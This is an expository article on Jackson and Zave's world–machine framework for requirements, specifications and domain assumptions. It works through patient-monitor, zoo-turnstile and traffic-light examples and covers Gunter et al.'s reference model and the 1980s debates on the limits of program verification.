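# Requirements, Specifications and Domain Assumptions in the World–Machine View of Software

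## The world, the machine and three kinds of statement

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people work out what a system should achieve and write it down precisely enough for others to build it. The world–machine view is an account of what they write down. Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed most of it in papers in the 1990s. They start from the observation that people want software to bring about conditions outside the computer, such as a lift arriving or a seat being booked by only one person. A program can affect these conditions only through a few signals at its edge, so the result also depends on facts about its surroundings. If the designers are wrong about those facts, the program can do exactly what they specified and still fail the people who wanted it.

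### The patient monitor

Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave illustrate the framework with a small example in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000). A hospital wants a nurse to be warned when a patient's heart stops. It has a computer with a sound sensor on the patient's chest and a buzzer at the nurses' station. The computer receives a sound level and can turn on the buzzer, but it has no direct connection to the heart or the nurse.

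The *world*, or environment, is the part of reality that people want the software to affect, or that affects the software. Here it includes the patient, the nurse, the ward and the air that carries the buzzer's sound. The *machine* is the computer together with the program to be written for it. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, points out that developers do not make the hardware but do, in effect, construct the machine, because their software turns a general-purpose computer into the particular device the customer needs. The boundary between the two depends on the job. For developers of an operating system kernel, all the other programs on the same computer belong to the environment.

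World and machine can influence each other only through *shared phenomena*, which are events and states that occur in both at once. When a lift controller switches on a motor, to take Jackson's example, the programmer and the manufacturer of the switch may have different names for what happens, but it is a single event. Each shared phenomenon also has a side that controls it. In the monitor the division looks like this:

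| Phenomenon | Where it occurs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's heartbeat | World only | World |
| The sound level at the chest sensor | World and machine | World |
| The buzzer signal | World and machine | Machine |
| The stored copy of the last sound reading | Machine only | Machine |

The hospital cares about the things in the top row, which the machine has no access to. This is normal, as Jackson observes that customers usually care about things some way down the causal chain from the machine. He adds that a requirement mentions shared phenomena only by accident, if at all.

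The framework sorts what people write about such a system into three kinds of statement:

- A *requirement* (R) is a condition that people want to hold in the world. If the patient's heart stops, a nurse receives a warning.
- A *specification* (S) is a condition on the machine's behaviour, in terms of shared phenomena only. If the sound level from the chest falls below a certain threshold, the machine sounds the buzzer.
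- A *domain assumption* (W) is a statement about the world that people take to be true and that the argument from S to R relies on. The monitor needs two of them: a stopped heart is quiet, so that the sound level falls below the threshold, and a nurse is always close enough to hear the buzzer.

The relation between the three is

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be deduced from those on its left. (Jackson's papers use E, for environment, instead of W.) In the monitor example, suppose the heart stops. The assumption about quiet hearts implies that the sound level drops below the threshold. The specification then implies that the buzzer sounds, and the assumption about the nurse implies that somebody hears it, which is the warning the hospital asked for. This kind of reasoning from W and S to R is called a *satisfaction argument*.

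Jackson insists that the relation is an entailment and not merely a true "if … then". Suppose an analyst forgets to write down the assumption about the nurse. In a ward that never leaves the station empty, it may still be true that whenever hearts are quiet and the program works, nurses get their warning. But nobody could deduce this from what the analyst wrote. To obtain the ⊢, the analyst has to include the assumption in W, where other people can see it and ask whether a nurse will be there.

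Even if the software works perfectly, R can fail when one of the assumptions is false. If the sensor picks up a ventilator or a conversation at the bedside, the sound level can stay above the threshold after the heart has stopped. The specification requires a buzzer only when the level is low, so the program correctly does not sound it, and nobody comes. If the nurse has gone to the far end of the building, the buzzer sounds on time but the nurse does not hear it. In either case, a tester who compared the program with its specification would find no fault, and a mathematical proof that the program meets S would remain valid. A false assumption does not guarantee disaster, since a doctor may happen to be in the room, but it removes the reason for expecting R to hold.

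Writing the argument out also shows that R does not rule out false alarms, so a machine that sounded the buzzer continuously would satisfy it. To prevent this, the hospital has to add a requirement that the buzzer stay silent while the heart beats. Meeting that requirement depends on a further assumption, that a beating heart always keeps the sound level above the threshold, which is false if the sensor slips off the patient's chest.

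Some assumptions are about physical measurements. The properties Jackson lists for his lift include that the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which passengers will not notice. If a worn brake lets the car coast for 10 inches, the car stops 1.75 inches too high, even though the controller has behaved in the same way.

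### Two moods

Jackson took the names for the remaining distinction from grammar. An *indicative* statement describes what is true regardless of what the machine does. An *optative* statement describes what the machine should bring about. W is indicative, while R and S are both optative.

The wording of an English sentence does not reliably show its mood. "A nurse hears the buzzer" could express a fact about the ward or a wish. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, therefore keep the two kinds of statement in separate descriptions and label each description as a whole. This also avoids having to reword the optative statements once the system is in place and works, when they become true and so describe how things are.

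According to Jackson, both kinds of statement describe the world with the machine installed and running. They differ in whether the world or the machine is to guarantee the condition, not in whether they describe the world before or after the machine arrives. So it is not enough that nurses stay near the station today. The assumption must still hold once the ward has the monitor, when staff who trust the buzzer may wander further away.

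Jackson's definition of W covers what "we know to be true" of the environment. This suits the lift car, which has to move vertically in its shaft, but it is too strong for the nurse, since nobody knows that she will always be within earshot. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a personal account of Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde separates properties that hold by natural law from hypotheses that may fail. He calls an assumption an *expectation* if it prescribes behaviour that the machine cannot enforce. The assumption that the nurse will be within earshot is an expectation, and somebody at the hospital has to act to keep it true, for instance by writing a rota.

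### Why "what" and "how" do not separate them

An older rule held that requirements state what a system should do and designs state how. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, explains the rule as a guard against *implementation bias*, the habit of building one particular solution into the description of a problem. But the rule does not distinguish R from S, because the same statement can be a *what* for one person and a *how* for another. "Sound the buzzer when the chest goes quiet" tells the programmer what the system should do, and leaves open how often to sample the sensor and how to store the readings. For the hospital, it is one of several ways to get a nurse to the bed. The hospital's requirement is also a *how*, because warning a nurse is a means of keeping the patient alive.

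Jackson and Zave met the same problem in their example of control software for a zoo turnstile. The requirement could be about the turnstile, about admitting and excluding visitors, or even about the zoo's profits, in which case the developers might properly recommend selling the land. Asking "what" the system should do doesn't settle this. Their remedy was to write down which phenomena in the world the requirement is about before stating it.

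The framework classifies statements by where the phenomena they describe are located, rather than by whether they describe what a system does or how it does it. According to a passage from Jackson's 1995 book, collected in Verhoeff's (2003) *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*, requirements are about phenomena of the environment, programs are about phenomena of the machine, and specifications are about the phenomena that the two share. Anyone can apply this test to a sentence without deciding how abstract it is. For example, "A nurse receives a warning" cannot be a specification, because it mentions something that the machine cannot reach.

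The test does not settle every case. Easterbrook imagines a customer who will have to maintain the software and employs only Java programmers. That customer can reasonably require the developers to use Java, even though the choice of programming language is clearly a *how*. Easterbrook counts this demand as a requirement because the reason for it lies in the customer's world. Jackson excludes such demands, along with budgets and deadlines, and considers only functional requirements, roughly those about how the system should behave and what effects it should have. The two writers use the word "requirement" for different purposes, and the satisfaction argument needs only Jackson's narrower sense.

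The specification also divides the labour. Once S is agreed, analysts can reason about nurses and hearts without knowing how the program works, and programmers can reason about the program without knowing about nurses or hearts. But this means a programmer can implement S correctly and never learn that the station is empty at night.

### Where the framework came from

Parts of the world–machine view existed well before Jackson and Zave combined them. In November 1978 the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) released a requirements document for the flight software of the Navy's A-7 aircraft. The preface to the second release, *Software Requirements of the A-7E Aircraft*, credits the original with a new approach to real-time embedded systems, which are computers built into equipment that they must control as events happen. Heninger (1980), in *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems*,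 presented the document as a model for others. The aircraft's software already existed, and her team had worked out techniques for stating its requirements precisely enough that a reader could check them for gaps and contradictions. Also in 1978, Jackson gave a conference paper on information systems which, according to van Lamsweerde, pointed out that the entities and events an analyst should consider belong to the real world around the software. In 1987 K. Yue asked, in the title of a workshop paper, what it means to say that a specification is complete. Van Lamsweerde credits Yue with an early suggestion that satisfaction arguments could answer questions about requirements. Logic programming already had a similar argument, in which a program and its environment together entail the specification.

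Van Lamsweerde remembers the years in between as confused. Notations multiplied, and it was often unclear whether a diagram depicted objects inside the software or their counterparts outside it. Zave recalls that she and Jackson were also puzzled by basic matters such as control and implementation bias, and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood them better. Their first joint answer was "Domain Descriptions", which Zave dates to 1992 and van Lamsweerde to the symposium of January 1993 where she and Jackson presented it. The turnstile paper followed in 1995. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" set out the whole framework in 1997, and Zave sums up its message by saying that for requirements the environment "is the only thing". The paper with the patient monitor condensed this material in 2000. The vocabulary has lasted, and the University of Waterloo's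 *Terminology*, a glossary for students, takes its definitions from "Four Dark Corners".

Jackson put the same concern to a wider audience in 1995 in "The World and the Machine", a keynote lecture to software engineers. Developers have to attend to both the world and the machine, and Jackson (1995) held that failing to balance the two harms their work and is partly responsible for the gulf between researchers and practitioners.

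The balance matters most where a failure can kill. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is the most rigorous tool programmers have in such cases. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, grants that some failures of critical systems come from programs that do not satisfy their specifications, but sees "good reason to think that most of them have other roots". This is an experienced engineer's judgement, and he gives no count to support it. The patient monitor shows how he could be right, because a proof about its program would cover the step from a low sound level to a buzzer but not the steps before and after it.

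## How a specification is derived from a requirement

The patient monitor's specification was easy to guess. More often, developers have to work out what the machine should do from a requirement and some knowledge of its surroundings. Jackson and Zave do this for the zoo turnstile in their 1995 paper. Zave recommends the paper as a complete example of the framework, and in 2005 it won a prize as the most influential paper of the 1995 software engineering conference.

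### Five events

The turnstile has a rotating barrier, a coin slot and an electrical connection to a small computer. A visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, and from there it keeps turning by itself and gently pushes the visitor into the zoo. When the lock is on, nobody can push the barrier as far as the intermediate position, but the lock cannot stop the barrier once it is there.

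The zoo's developers have to write the software for the computer, and cannot change the turnstile. Jackson and Zave begin with five kinds of event, and give each a designation, an informal rule for recognising it:

| Event | What happens | Shared with the machine? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | A visitor puts a valid coin in the slot | Yes | World |
| Push | A visitor pushes the barrier to the intermediate position | Yes | World |
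| Enter | A visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gets into the zoo | No | World |
| Unlock | The turnstile receives an unlocking signal | Yes | Machine |
| Lock | The turnstile receives a locking signal | Yes | Machine |

In this framework, controlling an event means being able to start it. Visitors control pushes, although the machine can prevent a push by locking the barrier. The machine can neither cause nor prevent the insertion of a coin.

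Whether the machine shares an event also depends on the wiring. If the turnstile sent the same signal for a coin as for a push, the machine would detect an event but could not distinguish a coin from a push. Jackson and Zave ignore the time that signals take to travel. If the delay mattered, they would count the cable as part of the world, and only the events at the computer's end as shared.

### Why the requirement is not yet a specification

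The zoo wants two things: nobody should enter without paying, and anyone who has paid should be allowed to enter. It does not want coins and entries to alternate, because a teacher may pay for a whole class before any of the children go through. The requirement about payment is therefore a condition on totals. At all times,

entries ≤ coins

where each word stands for the number of such events so far.

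Nobody can hand this to a programmer as it stands. Jackson and Zave give three rules that a requirement must obey before it counts as a specification:

- It mentions only shared phenomena.
- It constrains only phenomena that the machine controls.
- It states each constraint in terms of earlier events and states, so that the machine never has to reason from what will be true later.

The payment requirement breaks all of them. It mentions entries, which the machine cannot detect. The machine could keep the inequality true by making visitors pay or stopping them from entering, but it controls neither coins nor entries. The inequality must also hold after every event, so it constrains the totals after the machine has acted, but a program needs a test it can apply before acting.

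Jackson later described the form a finished specification should take. Programmers should be able to reduce it to two types of instruction. One type requires the machine to cause a certain event within a certain time whenever some condition holds, and the other forbids it to cause an event while a condition holds. The machine must be able to evaluate each condition from the history of shared phenomena alone.

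No machine could satisfy the requirement about visitors who have paid if it were taken literally, since a paid-up visitor may be stuck behind other people or a police cordon, or may not want to push the barrier. Jackson and Zave take it to mean that the machine will not prevent the visitor from entering, and leave even this in ordinary English until they can express it through the lock. Naumchev, Meyer and Rivera (2016), in *Unifying Requirements and Code*, rewrote the example in the programming language Eiffel and formalised the sentence directly. They treat entering as an operation with a precondition, and require that precondition to hold whenever there have been fewer entries than coins.

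Jackson and Zave compare the remaining work to program refinement, in which a programmer replaces the parts of a description that a computer cannot execute until only executable code is left. Here, developers replace the parts that the machine cannot reach. They must justify each replacement using W, the facts about the turnstile and its visitors, whereas a programmer relies on the rules of the programming language.

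### From entries to pushes to locks

The developers first have to remove entries from the requirement. The turnstile's construction gives them a suitable fact: pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. A visitor cannot enter without first pushing, and the next visitor cannot push until the previous one has entered. The number of entries is therefore always either equal to the number of pushes or one less. If the machine can keep pushes from exceeding coins, then

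entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and the requirement holds.

The new condition, pushes ≤ coins, is stronger than the original, entries ≤ coins. Suppose five visitors have paid and entered, and a sixth has just pushed the barrier without paying. There have been five coins, five entries and six pushes, so the new condition is broken but the original still holds. It will continue to hold if somebody inserts a coin before the barrier finishes turning. But the machine can't make anybody do that, and it can no longer stop the barrier. To ensure that there is never a sixth entry on five coins, it has to prevent the sixth push, even when a late coin would have arrived in time. Jackson and Zave call this strengthening inevitable. A turnstile with a brake that worked throughout the turn would have allowed a weaker condition.

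Pushes are shared, but visitors control them, so the developers need another fact that connects pushes to something the machine controls. Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. Therefore, whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, the machine should keep the barrier locked until another coin arrives.

Jackson and Zave assume that if the machine's signals to the lock alternate, starting with an unlock, then a push can happen only after an unlock and before the next lock. They don't say what happens if the machine sends two unlock signals in a row or starts with a lock signal, because "We do not know, and therefore must not describe". The mechanism might break, ignore the extra signal, or stick permanently open or shut. They define a separate state for the time after the alternation has been broken, and make no claim about pushes in that state.

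This leaves a gap in W that could have invalidated the argument. The developers close it by adding a constraint to S that the machine must alternate its signals, starting with an unlock. This keeps the turnstile out of the state they know nothing about. The constraint comes from that gap in their knowledge, not from the zoo's requirements, since no customer cares about the order of electrical signals. It restricts the controller very little, because a controller has almost no reason to unlock a barrier that is already unlocked. If somebody later discovers that the turnstile ignores extra signals, the developers can add this to W without changing anything they have already written.

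The Eiffel version by Naumchev and colleagues drops the proviso. In it, a push is possible only if there has been at least one unlock and the latest unlock came after the latest lock. This is simpler, but it covers every possible sequence of signals. If two unlock signals in a row jammed the real mechanism open, this version would be false, while Jackson and Zave's would still be true.

The finished specification has five parts:

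| Situation | What the machine must do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Alternate unlock and lock signals, starting with an unlock | Keep to the known behaviour of the lock |
| Locked, pushes equal coins | Not unlock | Nobody enters without paying |
| Unlocked, pushes equal coins | Lock within 760 milliseconds | Nobody enters without paying |
| Unlocked, fewer pushes than coins | Not lock | Visitors who have paid can enter |
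| Locked, fewer pushes than coins | Unlock within 250 milliseconds | Visitors who have paid can enter |

The specification follows all three rules because the machine can count coins and pushes, can record which signal it sent last, and controls both signals.

In their satisfaction argument, Jackson and Zave then state that three assumptions and these five instructions together entail the zoo's two requirements. The assumptions are that pushes and entries alternate, that the lock behaves as described, and that two minimum delays hold, which give the figure of 760 milliseconds. They admit that their steps are too informal to be a proof and that they skipped some subtleties about how visitors who have paid get in. One gap is that all three assumptions limit the order or speed of events, and none implies that a visitor can push an unlocked barrier. A barrier that had rusted solid would satisfy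 them all. The machine would unlock it on time and would not be preventing anyone from entering, so on Jackson and Zave's reading the entry requirement would hold, though no visitor would get into the zoo.

Some requirements have no specification that can be derived from them, because the world lacks the necessary properties. Jackson's example is a lift that should cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out early. The machine cannot determine from the buttons and floor sensors which passenger pressed a button or which one left, so no program can satisfy the requirement with ordinary lift equipment. Meeting it would require changing the lift, which Jackson calls environment engineering to distinguish it from software development. A specification for the zoo's payment requirement could not be derived either if the turnstile had no lock.

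### Where the time limits come from

The machine has to lock the barrier before anyone can make an unpaid push, so the developers need to know how soon such a push could come. Jackson and Zave suppose that the turnstile has hydraulic damping, which slows the barrier. The damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 milliseconds between an entry and the next push. Two pushes are therefore at least 760 milliseconds apart.

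The machine never unlocks the barrier when the number of pushes equals the number of coins. The barrier is therefore unlocked with no credit left only after a push uses up the last coin. The next push cannot come for at least 760 milliseconds, so the machine has that long to lock the barrier.

Jackson and Zave think the turnstile would be worse if the machine had to lock at once, although that would be a simpler requirement. If visitors are arriving in a steady stream, another coin will probably drop while the barrier is still turning, so a machine that waits a little can avoid locking and unlocking it again, and runs more smoothly. Such a machine is awkward to specify under the *reactive systems hypothesis*, the assumption that the machine always responds to one event before the next occurs. Many specifications rely on this assumption to avoid mentioning time.

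The 250-millisecond limit is a decision about how long a visitor who has just paid may reasonably stand in front of a locked barrier. The turnstile does not determine it, so the zoo could choose another figure if the computer could keep up. Relaxing the 760-millisecond limit, however, would require changing the dampers.

Naumchev and colleagues explain the 760 milliseconds as the time a person needs to turn the barrier completely and enter. In the original, the same number is an assumption about equipment, which a maintenance engineer can measure. Their explanation makes it an assumption about visitors, and a strong or hurried visitor could make it false.

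### Making the assumptions false

Suppose that the dampers wear out, so that the barrier completes its turn in 400 milliseconds. Ten visitors have paid and ten have pushed. The machine waits 700 milliseconds for another coin before locking, as the specification allows. After 450 milliseconds an eleventh visitor pushes without paying, and the machine cannot stop the barrier. Pushes and entries still alternate, and a locked barrier would still have held. The argument fails at the step from "the machine locks within 760 milliseconds" to "pushes never exceed coins".

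After one free visit, there have been eleven pushes and ten coins, but the instruction to lock applies only when pushes equal coins. None of the five instructions requires the machine to lock in this situation, because Jackson and Zave had shown that it could not arise. A program that followed the instructions exactly could leave the barrier open and let more people in free.

Suppose instead that the programmer had sensibly locked it anyway. The next visitor puts in a coin, which makes eleven of each, and the specification then does not allow the machine to unlock. That visitor has paid for the person in front and cannot get in. This does not violate the zoo's formal requirements, because they concern only totals, not who paid.

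A machine that locked the barrier immediately after the last paid push would have kept working with the worn dampers. Waiting to lock makes operation smoother, but it also makes the machine depend on the full 760 milliseconds, a figure that the specification gives without its source.

A broken lock makes a different step fail, because locking the barrier no longer guarantees that nobody can push it. If a visitor can force the barrier while the lock is on, pushes can still exceed coins even when the machine carries out every instruction. The machine still receives a signal for each push, so a programmer could make it raise an alarm when a push arrives at the wrong time.

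Now suppose that a visitor climbs over the barrier. The machine receives no signal, because the visitor did not push it. What goes wrong in the argument depends on what "enter" means. Jackson and Zave designate an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gets into the zoo. By this definition the climber has not entered. Pushes and entries still alternate, entries still do not exceed coins, and the argument is still sound, but its conclusion is no longer what the zoo wanted. The mistake is in how the zoo's wish was translated into a condition on those events.

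If the developers had counted any arrival inside the zoo as an entry, the climber would have made an assumption false instead. Ten coins and ten pushes would have been accompanied by eleven entries, so pushes and entries would no longer alternate, and the developers could not infer that entries never exceed pushes. The machine would still meet its specification, because pushes would not exceed coins. The broader definition does not keep climbers out, but it makes a statement in W false, and an analyst could have questioned that statement before the turnstile opened.

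### The same steps for a traffic light

Robert Seater and Daniel Jackson (not the Jackson of the turnstile example) later turned this way of working into a general procedure in *Problem Frame Transformations* (2006). The designer adds an assumption about one part of the world, uses it to rephrase the requirement, and checks that the assumption and the new version together imply the old version. The designer repeats these steps until the requirement refers only to phenomena shared with the machine. In the turnstile example, the first round adds the assumption that pushes and entries alternate and replaces "entries ≤ coins" with "pushes ≤ coins".

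One example is a temporary traffic light at roadworks, where cars from both directions share one stretch of road. The requirement is that a northbound and a southbound car are never on it together. The control unit cannot detect cars. It can only send pulses, each of which switches one of four lamps on or off. The lamps are a red and a green for each direction.

They first assume that no car is on the stretch unless the green lamp for its direction is on. Then it is enough for the two green lamps never to be on together. They next assume that a lamp is on exactly when it has received an odd number of pulses, which gives the specification that the unit must never have sent odd numbers of pulses to both green lamps. They checked each step with the Alloy Analyzer, which searches all cases up to a chosen size for a counterexample, and found none with up to ten cars and ten moments in time.

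The check could not reveal that the assumption about drivers was doubtful. If both lamps for a direction are off, drivers may conclude that the lights are out of order and go ahead. Seater and Jackson imagine the designer noticing this on rereading the assumption, and they argue that the designer might have missed it if nobody had written the assumption down. In their corrected version, the assumption is only that cars stay off the road when the green lamp is off and the red lamp is on.

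The corrected specification, however, does not fit the corrected assumption. It forbids only the combination of both green lamps on and both red lamps off. All four lamps can still be off at once, and the new assumption then allows cars to enter from both ends. Because the new assumption guarantees less about drivers than the old one did, the machine has to do more. It would have to ensure that at every moment at least one direction has its red lamp on and its green lamp off, but the corrected specification requires less of the machine than the original did.

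Seater and Jackson claim that a designer's poor choices can make a specification needlessly complicated, or leave no way to continue, but cannot make it wrong. That is true only if someone rechecks every step after a change. They report running Alloy on the two original steps, but not on the corrected step.

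## What must be proved, and what no proof can establish

Jackson and Zave admitted that their argument for the turnstile was too informal to be a proof. Gunter and colleagues set out what a complete proof must contain in the paper that uses the patient monitor as an example.

### Five descriptions

Their reference model has five written artefacts. The domain assumptions W, the requirement R and the specification S are already familiar. The other two are the program, P, and M, which describes the programming platform, meaning everything the programmers take for granted about the hardware, the operating system and the programming language. P and M together describe how the machine behaves.

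The model has a symbol for each of the four kinds of phenomenon in the patient monitor. The letter e marks phenomena that the environment controls, and s marks those that the system controls. The letter h means hidden from the other side, and v means visible to it.

| Symbol | Controlled by | Visible to | In the patient monitor | Descriptions that may mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_h | World | World only | Heartbeat, position of the nurse | W, R |
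| e_v | World | Both | Sound level at the sensor | All five |
| s_v | Machine | Both | Buzzer signal | All five |
| s_h | Machine | Machine only | Stored sound reading | P, M |

The shared phenomena are e_v and s_v.

### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

*Adequacy* is the satisfaction argument written as a formula. For every combination of e_h, e_v and s_v,

W ∧ S ⇒ R

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". The formula covers every possible combination, not just those that will occur in one particular ward, so it is as strong as the ⊢ of the original argument.

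An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so adequacy alone does not show that the requirement will be met. Suppose the hospital compiles W from two documents. According to one, a nurse is always within earshot of the buzzer; according to the other, nobody is during the nightly staff meeting. No ward can fit both, so W is always false and adequacy holds. It would also hold if the machine never sounded the buzzer, or if the requirement were that no nurse ever receive a warning. When an implication holds only because its premises can never all be true, this is called *vacuous satisfaction*.

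The hospital must therefore also show that W is consistent, meaning that at least one combination of events makes it true:

∃ e_h, e_v, s_v. W

where ∃ means "there is". But a contradiction can also enter through S. If one rule turns the buzzer on when the chest is quiet and another keeps it off at night, nothing the machine does can satisfy S when a heart stops at night. Adequacy then holds for that case, although no nurse hears anything.

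Gunter and colleagues deal with this through a condition they call *relative consistency*. A weaker condition, that at least one output satisfies both W and S for every input the world can produce, is not enough. They show this with a specification of the form "S1 or S2", where S1 agrees with W and S2 contradicts it.

Suppose W states that the buzzer signal never lasts longer than five minutes, because the electrician relied on this when choosing a cheap buzzer. Under S, the programmer may respond to the absence of a heartbeat sound with either a one-minute signal (S1) or a one-hour signal (S2). The weak condition holds because S1 is available. A programmer who has never seen W may still choose S2, and the program will meet S. But W rules out one-hour signals, so whenever a heart stops, the premises contradict each other and the proof holds only vacuously. In the real ward, the buzzer burns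 out, and the nurse gets no warning when the next patient's heart stops.

The stronger condition closes this loophole. For every e_v,

(∃ e_h, s_v. W) ⇒ (∃ s_v. S) ∧ (∀ s_v. S ⇒ ∃ e_h. W)

where ∀ means "for every". In words: take any inputs that could occur according to W. S must then allow the machine at least one response, and every response that S allows must be compatible with W. The contradictory night rule breaks the first half of this condition, and "S1 or S2" breaks the second.

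### Who owes what

The reference model divides the work between a buyer and a seller. The buyer, here the hospital, has to show that W is consistent, that S is adequate and that S is relatively consistent with W. The seller, who writes the program, has a single obligation. For every e_v,

(∃ s_v. S) ⇒ (∃ s_v, s_h. M ∧ P) ∧ (∀ s_v, s_h. M ∧ P ⇒ S)

That is, for any inputs to which S allows a response, the program must respond, and every response it can give must satisfy S. Neither W nor R appears in this formula.

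Together these obligations should give the hospital two results about the finished program. One is adequacy, W ∧ M ∧ P ⇒ R. To derive it, suppose that W, M and P all hold. Since W holds and S is relatively consistent, S permits some response to the inputs. The seller's obligation therefore applies, so M ∧ P implies S. Since S is adequate, W and S together imply R.

The derivation uses all three formulas, which the paper numbers 4 (adequacy of S), 5 (relative consistency of S) and 6 (the seller's obligation). Without formula 5, S might rule out every possible response to a quiet chest. The seller would then have no obligation in that case, and the program could do anything.

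The other result is that the program is relatively consistent with W. For any inputs that W allows, formula 5 guarantees a response that satisfies S, so by formula 6 the program also has a response, and all its responses satisfy S. By formula 5 again, they are all compatible with W. Adequacy of the program needs formulas 4, 5 and 6, but its relative consistency needs only 5 and 6, because it does not involve R. The paper's summary appears to swap the two results.

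### A sound design that fails the test

The zoo turnstile does not satisfy relative consistency. W allows the inputs "one push, no coins", because a visitor could push the barrier if the machine unlocked it without payment. Relative consistency therefore requires every response that S permits to these inputs to be compatible with W. S permits the machine never to unlock the barrier, which is what the zoo wants when the machine has received no coins. But according to W nobody can push a locked barrier, so this response cannot occur together with the inputs.

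The turnstile is correct, but the condition treats the world's behaviour as independent of what the machine does, whereas a lock is meant to prevent certain pushes. Gunter and colleagues concede that such cases need a different condition. A natural repair would be to consider only the inputs that the world could still produce after the signals the machine has sent. That would exclude a push on a barrier that has never been unlocked.

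### What none of the formulas compares

Suppose the hospital records that the sound level at the sensor falls below the threshold when a heart stops, and also that it never falls below the threshold. The second statement came from a technician who took measurements beside a noisy ventilator. The two statements are consistent, since both are true of a ward in which no heart ever stops. Adequacy holds because W implies that no patient will need a warning, and relative consistency holds as well. Both still hold if S requires the machine to keep the buzzer off forever, and a seller could easily prove that a program meets that specification. Every obligation is then satisfied, but no nurse is warned when a patient's heart stops, and the patient dies.

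The only mistake is that W is false, and no formula in the reference model could reveal it. Each obligation relates descriptions to other descriptions, and even the consistency check only compares the statements in W with one another, so none of the obligations compares W with the ward. This is the *model–reality gap*, the difference between the statements in a formal model and what is true of the thing it describes.

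The same gap exists for M and R. M describes a computer, and the actual computer may not match the description. R describes what people want, and they may want something else. The best-known arguments about the limits of verification, from the 1980s, each concern one of these three gaps, although they predate this vocabulary.

### Moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers had not anticipated. The officers who assessed the report did not believe it, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith concluded that a proof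 of the warning system's correctness would not have prevented the error.

Smith pictures a model standing between the computer and the world. The model simplifies the world by leaving out some details, and both the specification and the program are written in its terms. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to a model, but he wrote that "we have no theory" of how the model relates to the world. In the reference model's terms, W for the radar station would have had to include the statement that only missiles return signals of that kind. A proof could have used this statement without anyone thinking of the moon.

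Smith wanted computer scientists to speak of "relative consistency" instead of calling such proofs "correctness" proofs. He meant that a program and its specification are compatible, which is roughly what the seller has to show. The reference model also has a condition called relative consistency, but that condition relates the specification to the domain assumptions.

He illustrates another way to go wrong using a program that must find two numbers whose product is a given number. A programmer proves that the program meets this specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. After the programmer changes the specification to exclude 1, a new version may return −1 and −14. The fault is that the specification does not fully state what the programmer wanted. The reference model catches part of this problem. If R is written separately and says that neither factor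 is 1, an attempt to prove adequacy would show that a specification allowing 1 and 14 does not imply R. This does not help if the programmer leaves the same condition out of R.

Smith also imagines writing a contract for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees. A customer could complain after putting a running toaster inside it, using it upside down or unplugging it. The manufacturer would blame the customer, but then the contract should have described proper use, and Smith doubts that anyone could list every relevant circumstance. If he is right, W is always incomplete. This does not by itself make a satisfaction argument unsound, because the argument needs only the assumptions that its steps use. An argument about the refrigerator would have to assume that it is plugged in, but could omit its colour.

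Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, argues that an abstraction can leave things out without being false, disputing Smith's view that every abstraction distorts its subject to some degree. A scale model of an aircraft is a separate object that resembles the real one in some respects, but counting five oranges in a bowl picks out something that may be literally true of the bowl. Similarly, the domain assumption "pushes and entries alternate" omits nearly everything about visitors to a zoo and may still be exactly right.

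Ladkin also argues that a system can be rigorously specified even when it involves human behaviour, and mentions that parts of the Airbus A320's crew manual have a formal version. He would write the specification as a conditional, saying that if the operator behaves as specified, then the system and its environment will satisfy certain conditions. This is W ∧ S ⇒ R again, with the operator's behaviour as an expectation in W. Ladkin grants that this expectation is harder to guarantee than to state. He is less convincing about proof. He says he would certainly sleep more easily if all of Smith's warning systems were proven correct. Yet by his own definition a program is correct only relative to a specification, and a warning system could be correct in that sense and still report the moon as missiles.

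### Fetzer and the physical computer

The philosopher James Fetzer, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. People can prove things about an algorithm by deduction, but they can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concludes that program verification, understood as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, "is not even a theoretical possibility". In the terms of the reference model, a seller can prove that M and P imply S, but cannot prove that the computer on the nurses' desk behaves as M describes.

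The article provoked an angry response, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), in which Mark Ardis, Victor Basili and eight other computer scientists accused Fetzer of attacking a "straw man". They said nobody in the field claimed that a proof guaranteed what physical hardware would do. Fetzer replied that he was attacking the position of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had called programming an exact science and said that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text.

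After the logician Jon Barwise repeated the quotation in a mathematical journal, Richard Dudley of MIT pointed out that it was missing some words. Hoare had written of executing a program "in any given environment". In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) and a follow-up column, Barwise argued that the missing words do not settle the dispute. In his view, Fetzer is right if "environment" means the physical surroundings in which the program runs. Hoare is right if it means a mathematical description of those surroundings, but then his claim is only as useful as the description is accurate. Barwise calls the failure to distinguish a thing from a mathematical model of it the Fallacy of Identification.

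Fetzer's critics were only partly right that nobody held the view he attacked. In a draft reply to him, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy, another founder of the field, described the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases. But he also listed ways in which a verified program can still fail. The machine can break, its manual can describe it wrongly, the compiler or the proof checker can contain errors, and the specification may not be what the customer wanted.

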